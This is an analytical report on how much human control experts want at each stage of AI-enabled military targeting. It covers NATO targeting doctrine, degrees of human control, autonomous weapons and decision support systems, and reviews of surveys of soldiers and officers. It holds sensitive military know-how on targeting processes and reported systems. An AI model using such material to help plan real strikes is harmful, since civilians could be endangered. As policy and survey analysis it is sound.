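# Expert views on human control at each stage of AI-enabled targeting

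## Targeting stages and degrees of human control

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces decide what to attack, choose the means, carry out the attack and judge the result. Most of this work does not involve operating weapons. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, drew on interviews and conversations with more than fifty practitioners, from intelligence officers to commanders and legal advisers, and put intelligence staff's share of the work at roughly 85 to 90 percent. A single strike can follow months of analysis and several rounds of review.

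Armed forces now use artificial intelligence for parts of targeting. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) cite reported uses by Israel in Gaza and by the belligerents in the Russia–Ukraine war. How much human control people want over such systems may depend heavily on what the system is doing. An officer might let software search satellite images for missile launchers but refuse to let the same software fire at one. Research on this question therefore needs one scale for the stage of targeting and another for the degree of human control at that stage.

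### The joint targeting cycle

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) divides targeting into six phases, called the joint targeting cycle ("joint" because at least two services, such as an army and an air force, take part). Other doctrines count the phases differently, and Blanchard and Bruun condense them to four, but the steps are essentially the same. The phases overlap, and work can return to earlier ones, so they don't always run in numbered order. As a running example, suppose an adversary keeps ballistic missiles on truck-mounted launchers, and a truck near a town might be one of these launchers.

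Before phase 1, the North Atlantic Council, where NATO's member states sit, makes the political decision that a military operation is necessary and approves broad "target sets", such as missile forces or electric power. In phase 1, the commander of the joint task force, who runs the operation, turns this guidance into military objectives and sets limits, for instance on collateral damage (unintended harm to civilians and their property). At this stage the plan includes the aim of stopping missile attacks on the alliance's ports, but it does not yet identify the truck as a target. In June 2025, Blanchard and Bruun thought that AI help at this level was probably more an aspiration than a reality, although wargaming software may influence the goals indirectly.

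In phase 2, target development, analysts move from a category of target to specific targets. They study the missile force as a system of depots, fuel supplies, command posts and launch sites to learn which parts matter. Other staff check that the intelligence is correct and current. A Target Validation Board, under the commander or a delegate, then decides whether each candidate fits the objectives and complies with the law. A valid target goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if conditions apply to it, while protected sites such as hospitals go on a no-strike list. Armed forces reportedly already use AI in this phase. Software can nominate people as targets because their daily movements resemble those of existing suspects, and it can rank the nominations. For the launcher, the equivalent would be a program that compares the truck's shape and movement patterns with those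 of known launchers.

In phase 3, capabilities analysis, specialists match each target to a weapon or a non-lethal means and estimate the collateral damage. Software has helped with both jobs for years. Ekelhof names the Capability Analysis Tool, which predicts the effects of weapons, and DCiDE, which estimates collateral damage. Blanchard and Bruun mention a newer product, a chatbot that an American start-up advertised as a help in choosing munitions. NATO treats a damage estimate as an aid to the commander's judgement of what harm would be excessive, not as a replacement for it.

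In phase 4, the commander makes the formal decision by approving a ranked list of targets, which then serves as an order to the force's air, land, sea and special-operations components. AI influences this decision mostly through outputs from earlier phases, such as a ranking or a damage estimate. If software compiled the list, the commander still decides, but only about the targets the software selected.

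In phase 5, the components plan and carry out their missions. AI can follow a target's position, compare courses of action or indicate which weapon is available. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses mobile phone data to alert its operators when a chosen person reaches a given place. Autonomous weapons operate only in this phase.

In phase 6, assessment, intelligence and operations staff work out whether the strike destroyed the launcher and whether it harmed civilians, then recommend whether to attack again. Image-analysis software can help spot physical damage. Wider effects are much harder to measure, with or without AI. Ekelhof gives the example of a change in popular attitudes, which nobody can observe until people behave differently. The findings go back to phase 1, where the commander can adjust the objectives.

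### Dynamic targeting

A launcher on a truck may be gone before the planners have finished. Doctrine therefore separates deliberate targeting, for targets that staff know about early enough to schedule, from dynamic targeting, for those that appear or become urgent while an operation is under way. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, deliberate targeting looks 72 to 96 hours ahead. Whatever the force detects after the day's orders have gone out falls to dynamic targeting, which has six steps:

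- **Find.** A drone or satellite picks up something that may matter, here a long truck under some trees.
- **Fix.** Analysts point more sensors at the truck, identify it, establish its exact position and estimate how long it will stay.
- **Track.** Sensors keep the truck in view, along with any civilians nearby.
- **Target.** Staff check the law, the rules of engagement (the force's own orders on when it may use force) and the likely collateral damage, then pick a weapon and obtain final approval.
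- **Engage.** The chosen unit attacks.
- **Assess.** Staff examine the result and advise on another strike.

The 2021 NATO edition adds a seventh step, "exploit", before the assessment, to cover opportunities that the attack creates. Ekelhof uses the six-step version.

These steps take place within phase 5 of the larger cycle. Even a strike that staff planned days in advance goes through them, because the situation on the ground may have changed, but for such a strike the steps largely confirm earlier decisions. With an unplanned target such as the truck, somebody still has to validate it, choose a weapon, estimate the harm and approve the attack, so the "target" step becomes a hurried version of phases 2 to 4.

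A sample NATO matrix sets out in advance who may approve which urgent strike. The commander of the joint task force approves strikes on a loaded Scud launcher (the Scud is a Soviet-designed ballistic missile), and intelligence and operations staff both help identify the target. If the launcher is within range of NATO forces or key infrastructure, the instruction is to engage it at once with any available asset. A component commander can approve a strike on a dangerous air-defence missile, while a strike on a threatening national leader needs the approval of the Supreme Allied Commander Europe. Much of the human decision-making in dynamic targeting therefore happens before the target appears, when a commander writes the criteria.

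### Four degrees of human control

The second scale concerns what a person has to do at a given stage. Asking what happens if the person does nothing distinguishes most of its levels.

- **Direct control.** A person performs the task, perhaps with information from software. If the person does nothing, the task stays undone.
- **Human-in-the-loop.** The system prepares or proposes an action and then waits for approval. If the person does nothing, the proposal lapses and no action follows.
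- **Human-on-the-loop.** The system goes ahead by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. If the person does nothing, the action happens.
- **Full autonomy.** Once somebody has activated the system, it performs the task with no approval and no supervision. The action happens, and nobody is in a position to prevent it. Some authors say "off the loop".

If the human does not respond, the action does not proceed under direct control or human-in-the-loop, but it does under human-on-the-loop and full autonomy. Other differences separate the degrees within each pair. Direct control and human-in-the-loop differ in whether a human or the system prepared the action, and human-on-the-loop and full autonomy differ in whether a human could have stopped it.

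Authors use these labels differently, and some merge direct control with human-in-the-loop, presumably because both require a human to act before anything happens. The merger matters little when the question is who fires, but it matters more in target development, where an analyst who searches the pictures does quite different work from one who clicks "accept" on a program's finds. "Fully automated" is also ambiguous. Ekelhof applies it to a mode of the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, but if a crew is watching and can halt the fire, that mode counts as human-on-the-loop under the test.

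The table below shows how the suspected launcher would be handled at every stage under each degree of human control. The cells describe possibilities, some of which have no known counterpart in practice, such as unsupervised software that sets a campaign's objectives.

| Stage | Direct control | Human-in-the-loop | Human-on-the-loop | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: objectives | Commander makes launchers a priority | Software drafts the priority; commander must sign | Priority takes effect unless commander objects | Software sets the priority alone |
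| Phase 2: target development | Analysts study launch sites and list them | Software nominates sites; board must validate | Sites join the list unless staff remove them | Software lists sites; nobody reviews |
| Phase 3: capabilities analysis | Specialists pick a weapon and estimate harm | Software proposes both; specialist must accept | Proposal stands unless specialist changes it | Software settles both |
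| Phase 4: commander's decision | Commander ranks and approves targets | Software ranks; commander must approve | Ranking becomes an order unless commander stops it | Ranking becomes an order |
| Phase 5: find | Analyst spots the truck on video | Software flags it; analyst must open a case | Software opens a case; analyst can close it | Software opens a case unseen |
| Phase 5: fix | Analyst identifies and locates the truck | Software suggests "launcher"; analyst must confirm | Label stands unless analyst rejects it | Label stands |
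| Phase 5: track | Operator steers the drone's camera | Software asks to follow; operator must agree | Drone follows; operator can take over | Drone follows unsupervised |
| Phase 5: target | Staff check law and harm; commander approves | Software builds a strike option; commander must approve | Option goes ahead unless commander vetoes it | Software approves the strike |
| Phase 5: engage | Crew aims and fires | Weapon aims, then waits for the crew | Weapon fires unless crew aborts | Weapon fires |
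| Assess (last step and phase 6) | Analyst compares images | Software drafts a report; analyst must accept | Report goes out unless analyst blocks it | Report goes out unread |

The degree of human control can differ from stage to stage within a single strike. Software might find and track a truck under light supervision, a commander might approve the proposed attack, and a crew might aim by hand. There is then no single answer to whether "the system" has a human in the loop.

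The degree of human control also depends on how large a task one considers. Ekelhof describes aircraft whose crew flicks a "consent" switch at the start of the mission, after which the aircraft automatically releases flares and other countermeasures as soon as it detects jamming. The crew has approved the use of countermeasures for the whole mission but not any individual release. The same ambiguity would arise if a commander authorised a drone to attack any launcher it found in one valley over six hours.

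### Decision support systems and autonomous weapons

A decision support system analyses data and recommends targets or actions to people, but does not itself apply force. An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human intervention after someone activates it, though what counts as "selecting" is disputed. Neither has to contain AI; some classifications of autonomous weapons include landmines.

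Blanchard and Bruun distinguish decision support systems from autonomous weapons by when they are used and what they do. Decision support systems can be used in any phase of the targeting cycle, but autonomous weapons only during the execution of a mission. An autonomous weapon carries out a targeting decision that people made earlier in general terms ("attack launchers of this type"), whereas a decision support system leaves the decision about a particular target to its user. Errors therefore lead to harm in different ways. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a timber lorry for a launcher will attack it unless something intervenes, but the same mistake by a decision support system endangers the lorry only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

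This distinction does not correspond exactly to the four degrees of control. Under Blanchard and Bruun's definition, an autonomous weapon may have a supervisor who can override it, so it can be either human-on-the-loop or fully autonomous. A decision support system could also run without anyone approving its steps, for example by adding sites to a list of candidate targets overnight, but it would still not apply force.

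The same equipment can serve as decision support or as an autonomous weapon. In the Patriot's manual mode, a human operator decides whether to engage a target the system has detected, while in its "auto-fire" mode the system engages by itself. Operators' habits can also turn decision support into an autonomous weapon in practice. Israel's Habsora ("Gospel") system reportedly recommends targets in rapid cycles, while formal authority to strike stays with a human. Blanchard and Bruun warn that under time pressure, and with automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough), an operator may come to approve recommendations passively.

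Some of the most automated weapons in service fall outside the targeting cycle. The Phalanx gun on warships, the Patriot and Israel's Iron Dome can detect, track and engage incoming missiles by themselves, and such systems have existed for decades. Ekelhof leaves them out of the analysis because self-defence allows little planning time and involves no elaborate targeting process. Expert approval of automatic fire against an incoming missile is therefore only weak evidence that experts would approve of automatic fire against the launcher that sent it.

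### Legal duties and meaningful human control

The people who plan and carry out an attack must obey international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, at every stage of targeting and under every degree of human control. Three of its duties matter most for targeting. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the civilian harm attackers expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precaution requires them to do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend the attack if the target proves not to be military or the expected harm proves excessive.

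For the truck near the town, distinction requires judging whether it is a launcher, and proportionality requires judging whether the military advantage of destroying it justifies the expected harm to the town. Precaution might mean waiting until it has driven away from the houses. In cases of doubt, NATO doctrine presumes that an object normally in civilian use is not contributing to military action. The United States entered a reservation, arguing that customary international law contains no such presumption.

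People bear these duties and the responsibility for meeting them. Blanchard and Bruun report broad agreement that the law lets people rely, within limits, on automated tools to help them comply. There is much less agreement on where those limits lie. The standard most often proposed for setting them is meaningful human control, which requires humans to have enough understanding, time and power over an attack to answer for it. Its exact content is disputed. When Ekelhof wrote in 2018, states and commentators were using several rival phrases, such as "appropriate levels of human judgment", and had not settled whether the control should apply to the weapon, its critical functions or each individual attack.

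A place on the four-degree scale does not settle whether human control is meaningful, as a routine bombing mission shows. In *Autonomous weapons*, a 2018 post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Ekelhof describes an F-16 pilot assigned to bomb a military compound on a night of cloud and heavy rain. Staff at headquarters have already validated the compound as a target and judged the risk of collateral damage low. The pilot flies to the right area, a computer suggests when to release the bomb, the pilot presses a switch, and the satellite-guided bomb steers itself to the coordinates. The pilot typically never sees the target and does no legal analysis.

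The release has a human in the loop because no bomb falls unless the pilot acts. The campaign group Article 36 nonetheless holds that pressing a fire button on a computer's cue, without awareness of the situation, is not human control in any substantive sense. Ekelhof replies that control in such missions is distributed among the many people who set the objectives, approved the compound and chose the bomb, and that a test applied only to the pilot leaves them out. That reply applies better to a fixed compound than to a moving launcher, because dynamic targeting leaves far less time for the same decisions and the person at the weapon may have to make more of the legal judgement.

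## Surveys that ask about separate targeting stages

A researcher could use the table of stages and degrees almost unchanged as a survey. Respondents would mark the least human control they would accept at each of the ten stages, and the researcher would compare the answers of engineers, officers and lawyers. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a survey, either as an ordinary questionnaire or as a Delphi study (in which experts answer in several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds). Defence institutes don't publish everything, so an unpublished one may exist.

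*Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring views on human control at each stage. It contains four questionnaires for soldiers, one of which goes through the phases of an attack one by one. But that questionnaire measures how certain the software's output must be before a soldier acts on it, not how much control the soldier keeps. Other surveys cover scattered parts of the table.

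### Parts of the table that surveys cover

Most survey questions belong in the "engage" row because they are about autonomous weapons, which, as Blanchard and Bruun point out, operate only during the execution of a mission. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, covers weapons that target and fire on their own once a human has activated them. It also covers surveillance technology, which bears some relation to the "find" step, and algorithms for storing and transporting supplies, which is not part of targeting. The respondents were judging whether researchers should work on these technologies, and a person can support that work while wanting a human to approve every use of the result.

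*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence about one boundary. In its survey of 111 American national security practitioners, 56 percent would draw a red line at lethal autonomy without human authorization. In the table, that is the line between human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop at the moment of attack. The result does not address how the target got onto a list, or whether the same people would let software put it there.

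Two military surveys cover other targeting stages. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) had West Point cadets identify a target, which corresponds to the "fix" step, but they measured how advice changed the cadets' answers, not how much control the cadets wanted. In *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen asked Finnish officers what they thought of AI that collects data, builds a picture of the battlefield or runs a limited operation, but each of those tasks spans several stages.

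The best model for the table's columns comes from research on the general public. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, varies the degree of automation separately from whether the use is lethal, so it can show whether people object to automation itself or to automated killing. But lethality is only a rough substitute for the targeting stage. Software that nominates a truck as a missile launcher does not itself kill anyone, but the nomination may be the decision that most affects whether the driver is killed.

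Some experts have complained about questions that lump functions together. One respondent to the expert survey in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) warned that the answers "will change function by function", and held that no machine would ever replace the human in the fire-control loop. Another disliked human-on-the-loop and wanted a human component in decisions about weapons, navigation and anything else that could injure someone. Two remarks don't establish what experts in general think, but they suggest that a single question about "autonomy" forces some respondents to average over tasks they would treat differently.

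None of these surveys has a question about who should match a weapon to a target, estimate the collateral damage or assess the strike afterwards. Lawyers are the profession most clearly missing among the respondents. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed people from a wide range of backgrounds, including diplomacy and nuclear weapons, but their list of respondents' areas of expertise has no legal category.

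### Four questionnaires for soldiers

Mezzacappa and colleagues work at the U.S. Army's Armaments Center in New Jersey, which develops weapons, and wanted guidance for its engineers. Between December 2023 and September 2024 they questioned more than 130 soldiers, most of them American. Some answered in person after live-fire training or force-on-force exercises (mock battles between units), and others answered online. Under these conditions the researchers could collect little information about the respondents, so nobody can compare the answers of sergeants and officers, for example.

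| Questionnaire | Respondents | Form | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems | 88 | 15 free-text questions | Opinions and advice on fully autonomous lethal weapons |
| Robotic Assets | 140 | 10 statements, rated by agreement | Robots on the battlefield, not necessarily armed |
| AI Confidence | 22 | 18 questions, answered in percentages | Confidence an AI must report before the soldier acts |
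| AI Reported Confidence Levels | 10 | 16 questions, answered in percentages (a pilot) | The same, under two different rules of engagement |

The four groups total 260, about twice the "over 130" soldiers reported in the paper's abstract, so many soldiers probably filled in more than one form.

The AI Confidence questionnaire is the one survey that asks about separate stages. Its eighteen questions cover three targets (a human, a four-legged robot and a vehicle) at different phases of the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to attacking it. If each question paired one target with one phase, there would be six phases, the same number as the steps of dynamic targeting. But the paper doesn't list the phases, so this match is a guess. The paper also doesn't break down the results by phase or target, so it doesn't show whether soldiers ask for more certainty before an attack on a person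 than before an attack on a robot.

The paper summarizes the answers across all four questionnaires. The soldiers were generally more comfortable with AI for non-lethal tasks, such as detecting and identifying targets and keeping watch, than for lethal ones. Their views on lethal autonomous weapons ranged from refusing ever to use one to fully accepting AI decisions on identification, targeting and engagement. Between these positions, some would accept such a weapon if a human supervised it, gave permission or pulled the trigger.

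The middle group is hard to place on the scale of control. Pulling the trigger is direct control, or at least human-in-the-loop, while giving permission is human-in-the-loop and supervision may be no more than human-on-the-loop. Mezzacappa and colleagues combine all three in one phrase, and they concede that future questionnaires should separate semi-autonomous from fully autonomous systems more sharply. The answers provide evidence about the two ends of the scale but very little about the boundary in the middle, which is the subject of much of the policy argument.

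The soldiers also wanted commanders and operators to be able to control the weapon throughout the kill chain, above all through an emergency stop that could prevent friendly fire or civilian harm. An emergency stop is most useful on a machine that is already acting by itself, so soldiers who ask for one have presumably thought about human-on-the-loop supervision, if only as something to guard against. They also expected to stay physically close to the system and to watch it more carefully than usual.

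Much of the soldiers' reluctance came from worries they might have about any new equipment, such as malfunctions, weather, battery life and network connections, and had little to do with autonomy. They also doubted that the software would adapt when something unexpected happened. On the whole, they still encouraged development and expected autonomous weapons to make units more lethal, help soldiers survive and reduce their workload, though they did not regard the machines as teammates or as substitutes for human fighters.

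The soldiers' attitudes may also be less fixed than they appear in a survey. They asked for a system's record of successes and failures on similar missions, for independent third-party tests, and most of all for direct experience with the system in bad conditions. Soldiers who say "never" to an abstract weapon might change their answer after a month with a real one, and others might become more opposed. Mezzacappa and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about their own method, and recommend asking soldiers about particular functions of particular systems they have just used or at least seen demonstrated. They describe their main aim as finding out which questions to ask.

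### Confidence thresholds and degrees of control

In the paper, the mean confidence that soldiers required was 70 to 80 percent, and the minimum was apparently 60 percent. These figures don't measure how far soldiers trust AI to act, so they don't indicate a position on the scale of control.

Suppose that software marks the suspected truck on a screen and labels it "launcher, 75%". The number describes how strong the evidence is. It leaves open who does what next, and the same threshold fits every degree of control:

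| Degree of control | A 75% threshold at the "engage" step |
|---|---|
| Direct control | Crew reads the score, and aims and fires only at 75% or more |
| Human-in-the-loop | Weapon aims at 75%, then waits for the crew |
| Human-on-the-loop | Weapon fires at 75% unless the crew aborts |
| Full autonomy | Weapon fires at 75% |

A soldier who requires less confidence in an AI system's label can still keep more control over the decision to fire. One soldier might require 99 percent confidence but be content to let the weapon fire by itself once the label reached that level. Another might act on a label at 60 percent confidence, but treat it as a tip to check before making the decision personally.

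The wording also sets the degree of control in advance. Mezzacappa and colleagues asked what confidence an AI would have to report for the *soldier* to act. A soldier therefore acts at every phase, and respondents could not use a percentage to indicate that they would let the system proceed alone.

Who sets the threshold is a separate issue that does concern control. Kahn and colleagues argue that the use of Lavender, an Israeli system that helps identify suspected combatants, reflected the confidence levels that human commanders had accepted, and they treat those levels as rules of engagement. On that account, the commander makes an important decision before any particular target appears, as a NATO commander does when writing down who may approve a strike on a Scud launcher. This leaves open whether anyone then looks at the individual case. In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly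 using Artificial Intelligence*, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff separate the two by treating human oversight as something to adjust according to the risk a commander will accept. A survey could do the same by asking separately, at each stage, how sure the system must be and what the human must do.

The confidence figures still suggest how much error soldiers might tolerate. If the software is calibrated, 75 percent of the identifications it reports at 75 percent confidence are correct, so a soldier who acts on 100 such reports acts on 25 wrong ones. In the free-text answers, however, soldiers demanded at least 90 percent accuracy in telling friend from foe, or at most 10 errors in 100. Some wanted 100 percent accuracy for friendly forces and civilians, with no chance of friendly fire.

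The two sets of answers seem contradictory, and perhaps they partly are. When asked how accurate something should be, people often set a stricter standard than their own choices imply. But both sets of answers could be sincere for at least three reasons.

A threshold is a minimum, so a soldier who acts at 75 percent also acts at 85 and 95. If the reports above the threshold were spread evenly between 75 and 100 percent, they would average 87.5 percent, and 12 or 13 in 100 would be wrong instead of 25. A threshold of 80 percent would raise the average to 90, which matches the lower demand in the free-text answers. No threshold below 100 percent can meet the demand for zero errors.

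"Action" may also mean different things at different phases. Early in the kill chain, it might mean turning a second camera towards the truck, where a false alarm would waste a few minutes. A soldier who required 60, 65, 70, 75, 85 and 95 percent over six successive phases would average 75 percent but still require 95 before an attack. The paper leaves unclear whether the soldiers answered like this. If "70–80%" is the range of averages for individual questions, even the question about attacking a person averaged no more than 80 percent. If it describes averages over several phases, the requirement for an attack could be much higher.

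The third possibility is that accuracy and confidence are different quantities, and they can differ widely. If 50 of 1,000 trucks on a road are launchers, a system that classifies 90 percent of each kind correctly will flag 45 launchers and 95 ordinary trucks. Only 45 of its 140 alerts, about 32 percent, are right. This system meets the soldiers' demand for 90 percent accuracy. But if it were calibrated and gave every alert the same confidence score, that score would be about 32 percent, and a soldier with a 75 percent threshold would ignore every alert. In this case, the confidence threshold is a much stricter standard than the accuracy requirement. If half the trucks were launchers, 90 percent of the alerts would be right, and the soldier would act on all of them.

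A percentage therefore means little unless the question states what it is a percentage of. The pilot questionnaire with ten respondents has a similar problem because it has the soldiers answer under two rules of engagement. Under "weapons tight", in the usual military sense, a crew may fire only at what it has positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly. If the software gives the truck a 60 percent chance of being an enemy launcher, 35 percent of being a civilian lorry and 5 percent of being a friendly vehicle, its confidence is 60 percent for "hostile" but 95 percent for "not friendly". The legal duty of distinction protects a civilian lorry under either rule, but the 95 percent figure does not show the 35 percent chance that the truck is one.

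All of these numbers concern only the target's identity. A system could identify the launcher with 99 percent confidence and provide no information about whether the harm to the nearby town would be excessive. Staff weigh that harm at the "target" step, so the confidence a soldier requires there covers only part of the decision.

### What 22 answers can show

Mezzacappa and colleagues warn readers to treat the thresholds with caution because so few soldiers answered. Suppose, for example, that 13 of the 22 soldiers had said they would let an AI identify a vehicle without a human check. That is 59 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval, calculated by Wilson's method (a standard choice for small samples), runs from about 39 to 77 percent. The true share among soldiers at large could therefore be a clear minority or more than three quarters.

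The same percentage would have a narrower interval in the larger questionnaires. For 52 of 88 respondents, the interval is about 49 to 69 percent, which doesn't quite establish a majority, and for 83 of 140 it is 51 to 67 percent. In the pilot, 6 of 10 would give 31 to 83 percent, which rules out very few of the views people hold. Unfortunately, the questions about separate phases went to only 22 soldiers.

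A sample of 22 soldiers can easily miss rare opinions. Even if none of them refused outright to act on an AI's report, up to about 15 percent of soldiers in general might still refuse. In an army, that could be many people, including some who operate the systems.

These intervals also assume a random sample, but the soldiers surveyed had either taken part in certain exercises or come across the form online. They may have been more interested in new equipment than most soldiers, and they knew that weapons engineers wanted their advice. A wider interval can't correct for this, because the answers might be skewed in one direction.

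The uncertainty in averages, such as the 70 to 80 percent confidence level, depends on how much the soldiers' answers varied, which the paper doesn't report. If the standard deviation was 20 points, which seems a reasonable guess for answers on a percentage scale, the margin of error on an average of 22 answers would be about 9 points either way. A difference between 72 percent for one phase and 78 percent for another could then easily be noise. But the same 22 people answered both questions, so the difference would be convincing if nearly all of them had gone up by about six points. Each soldier's answers would show whether they did.

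Comparisons between professions need still more people. If 13 of 22 officers and 8 of 22 lawyers accepted human-on-the-loop tracking, the gap would be 23 percentage points, but its 95 percent interval would still include zero. A researcher needs roughly 90 people in each group, or 270 for three professions, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference between 50 and 70 percent acceptance. Recruiting 90 military lawyers who know the targeting process would be difficult in most countries.

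Comparing three professions in pairs at each of ten stages takes 30 tests. Even if the professions did not differ at all, the usual 5 percent standard would be expected to produce one or two "significant" differences by chance. A survey covering all three professions and all ten stages should therefore name its main comparisons beforehand or apply a stricter standard to all 30. Nobody seems to have run such a survey, perhaps partly for this reason, although a simpler explanation is that few researchers have access to all three groups.

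### Averages that hide a split

Even a large survey of the full table could mislead if its authors reduced each stage to one typical answer. The four degrees form a ranking, and it is tempting to number them from 1 (direct control) to 4 (full autonomy) and report the median, the answer in the middle when all the answers stand in order. Here are two imaginary groups of 22 experts, each of whom has marked the furthest degree of automation they would accept for tracking the truck:

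| Furthest degree accepted | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct control | 0 | 11 |
| 2. Human-in-the-loop | 11 | 0 |
| 3. Human-on-the-loop | 11 | 0 |
| 4. Full autonomy | 0 | 11 |
| **Median** | **2.5** | **2.5** |

Group A nearly agrees. Its members could probably settle on a rule after a short discussion, perhaps automatic tracking with approval required near houses. In Group B, half the experts want a human to steer the camera and half want no human involved, so nobody holds the compromise position at the median. Group B's median is also unstable, because it would fall from 2.5 to 1 if a single expert moved from full autonomy to direct control.

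The mean is also 2.5 in both groups, but using it requires the extra assumption that the degrees are equally spaced. There is no good reason to assume this. At the "engage" step, moving from 1 to 2 changes only who aims, while moving from 2 to 3 means the weapon shoots instead of waiting.

The soldiers could be split in this way over lethal autonomous weapons. Mezzacappa and colleagues report views from outright refusal to full acceptance, but not how many soldiers held each one. There could be two large camps, or most soldiers could be in the middle with only one person at either end. The difference matters because an army with two camps would have to expect some crews to switch off an autonomous mode that others relied on.

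Averages can also hide how opinions are distributed when respondents rank items instead of rating them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had practitioners pick their top three worries about AI in the military, then gave three points for a first place, two for a second, one for a third and none for the rest. Lethal systems that make the final decision without human authorization had the second-highest average. Under this scoring, an item would average exactly one point if a third of respondents put it first and the rest left it out, or if every respondent put it third. The average would be the same for a worry that alarms a minority and a mild one that everybody shares. The simplest remedy is to report how many people gave each answer. Turunen and Keinonen do this for their officers' responses, on a five-point scale from full disagreement to full agreement, and do not combine them into one score.

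## Surveys of officers, engineers and AI researchers

Researchers who survey a single profession usually describe an AI system, vary features such as what it does, how accurate it is or who supervises it, and compare the answers. They rarely specify which stage of targeting the system belongs to, so their results can't fill in the table of stages and degrees row by row. The results can show which features make officers or engineers more willing to accept a system, and roughly how much each feature matters.

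### Two experiments with American officers

Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer who teaches at the Army War College, ran two experiments in October 2023 with officers studying there and at the Naval War College. Lushenko sought out majors, lieutenant colonels, colonels and their naval equivalents, the group that future generals and admirals will come from. Many had deployed to combat and made decisions about drones.

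Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, describes the first experiment. Each officer read one scenario, then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from 1 to 5. Four scenarios combined two levels of decision with two kinds of oversight, and a fifth left both open as a baseline. Each combination has a nickname:

| | Human oversight | Machine oversight |
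|---|---|---|
| **Tactical decisions** | "Centaur" | "Minotaur" |
| **Strategic decisions** | "Mosaic" | "Singleton" |

Tactical decisions are battlefield decisions, such as whether to destroy an arms cache. Strategic decisions match war aims to forces and methods, which puts them in phase 1 of the targeting cycle or above it. Lushenko's example of human oversight is the Reaper drone, which can fly on autopilot while people make the targeting decisions, so an attack has at least a human in the loop. "Machine oversight" covers systems that people supervise little or not at all, so it combines human-on-the-loop systems with fully autonomous ones.

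Officers trusted the singleton least, at 18.8 percent below the baseline. Trust in the mosaic was 10.5 percent below the baseline, so human oversight of strategic AI reduced the loss of trust by almost half. Support for the singleton was 18.3 percent below the baseline, nearly the same drop as for trust. Officers supported the minotaur combination most, with support differing from the baseline by only about 6.5 percent, and they supported it significantly more than they trusted it.

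Lushenko argues this is because officers expect such systems to shorten the time between detecting and striking a target, which senior leaders regard as the key to beating a strong opponent. Officers may also feel obliged to embrace a kind of warfare they have doubts about, because the Army and Navy are building their plans around it.

The article concludes that officers consistently prefer human control. That fits the strategic half of the experiment but is hard to reconcile with the tactical half, where officers supported machine oversight more than human oversight. Support may be the more relevant rating for judging how much control people will accept, since an officer who backs the adoption of a weapon has in some sense accepted it, even if they still doubt its reliability. Still, backing a technology because rivals might get it first does not mean approving every use of it.

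In the podcast episode *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke discuss the paper that introduced the minotaur, a man with a bull's head, as an image for machines that direct human fighters. According to the paper, AI is likely to make decisions mostly at the strategic level and much less often about whether to kill. If so, machines will first take over decisions at the level where these officers trusted them least.

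The second experiment, in Lushenko's *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), separated the effects of more features. It used a conjoint design, in which people rate packages of features that a computer has combined at random. Each officer rated nine imaginary AI systems that the US Army might use in a large war against an equal opponent. The systems differed in platform, purpose, precision, autonomy, civilian deaths, soldiers saved, contribution to the mission, regulation and which other country had adopted them. Because the combinations are random, the average ratings of fully and partly autonomous systems can be compared directly. Lushenko also presents the results in the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, which gives the sample as nearly 100 officers and more than 800 ratings.

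The table gives the main averages on a scale where 0 is strong distrust, 0.5 is neutral and 1 is strong trust.

| Feature | Version | Mean trust |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Mixed, with some human control | 0.68 |
| | Full | 0.59 |
| Purpose | Intelligence collection | 0.68 |
| | Protection | 0.66 |
| Precision | Maximum | 0.70 |
| | Substantial | 0.62 |
| | Moderate | 0.59 |
| Civilian deaths | Highest number | 0.47 |
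| Soldiers saved | Lowest number | 0.58 |
| Contribution to the mission | High | 0.67 |
| Regulation | International | 0.67 |
| | American | 0.66 |

Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with mixed control, which is a drop from about 3.7 to 3.4 on the original five-point scale. The effect is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but average trust in fully autonomous systems was still above neutral. Individual officers often held firmer views than the average. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

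The effect of purpose was smaller. Officers trusted systems for intelligence collection 0.07 more than systems for strikes, which implies an average of about 0.61 for strikes. The gain for protection was 0.05 and was significant only at the 10% level (p < 0.10). Purpose and autonomy also interacted, with the combination of strikes and full autonomy lowering trust by 0.12. So an officer who is fairly comfortable with an unsupervised system that relays messages may be much less comfortable with one that carries out strikes.

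More human control did not always bring more trust. Officers trusted manually operated AI more than fully autonomous AI, but less than AI that mixed human and machine control. Lushenko sees this as a sign that officers struggle to settle on the right amount of oversight. The result may also reflect the study's definition of trust as the expectation that a technology will perform reliably. Someone might expect a person and a machine together to hit the right target more often than either alone, without having a view on who should decide whether to fire.

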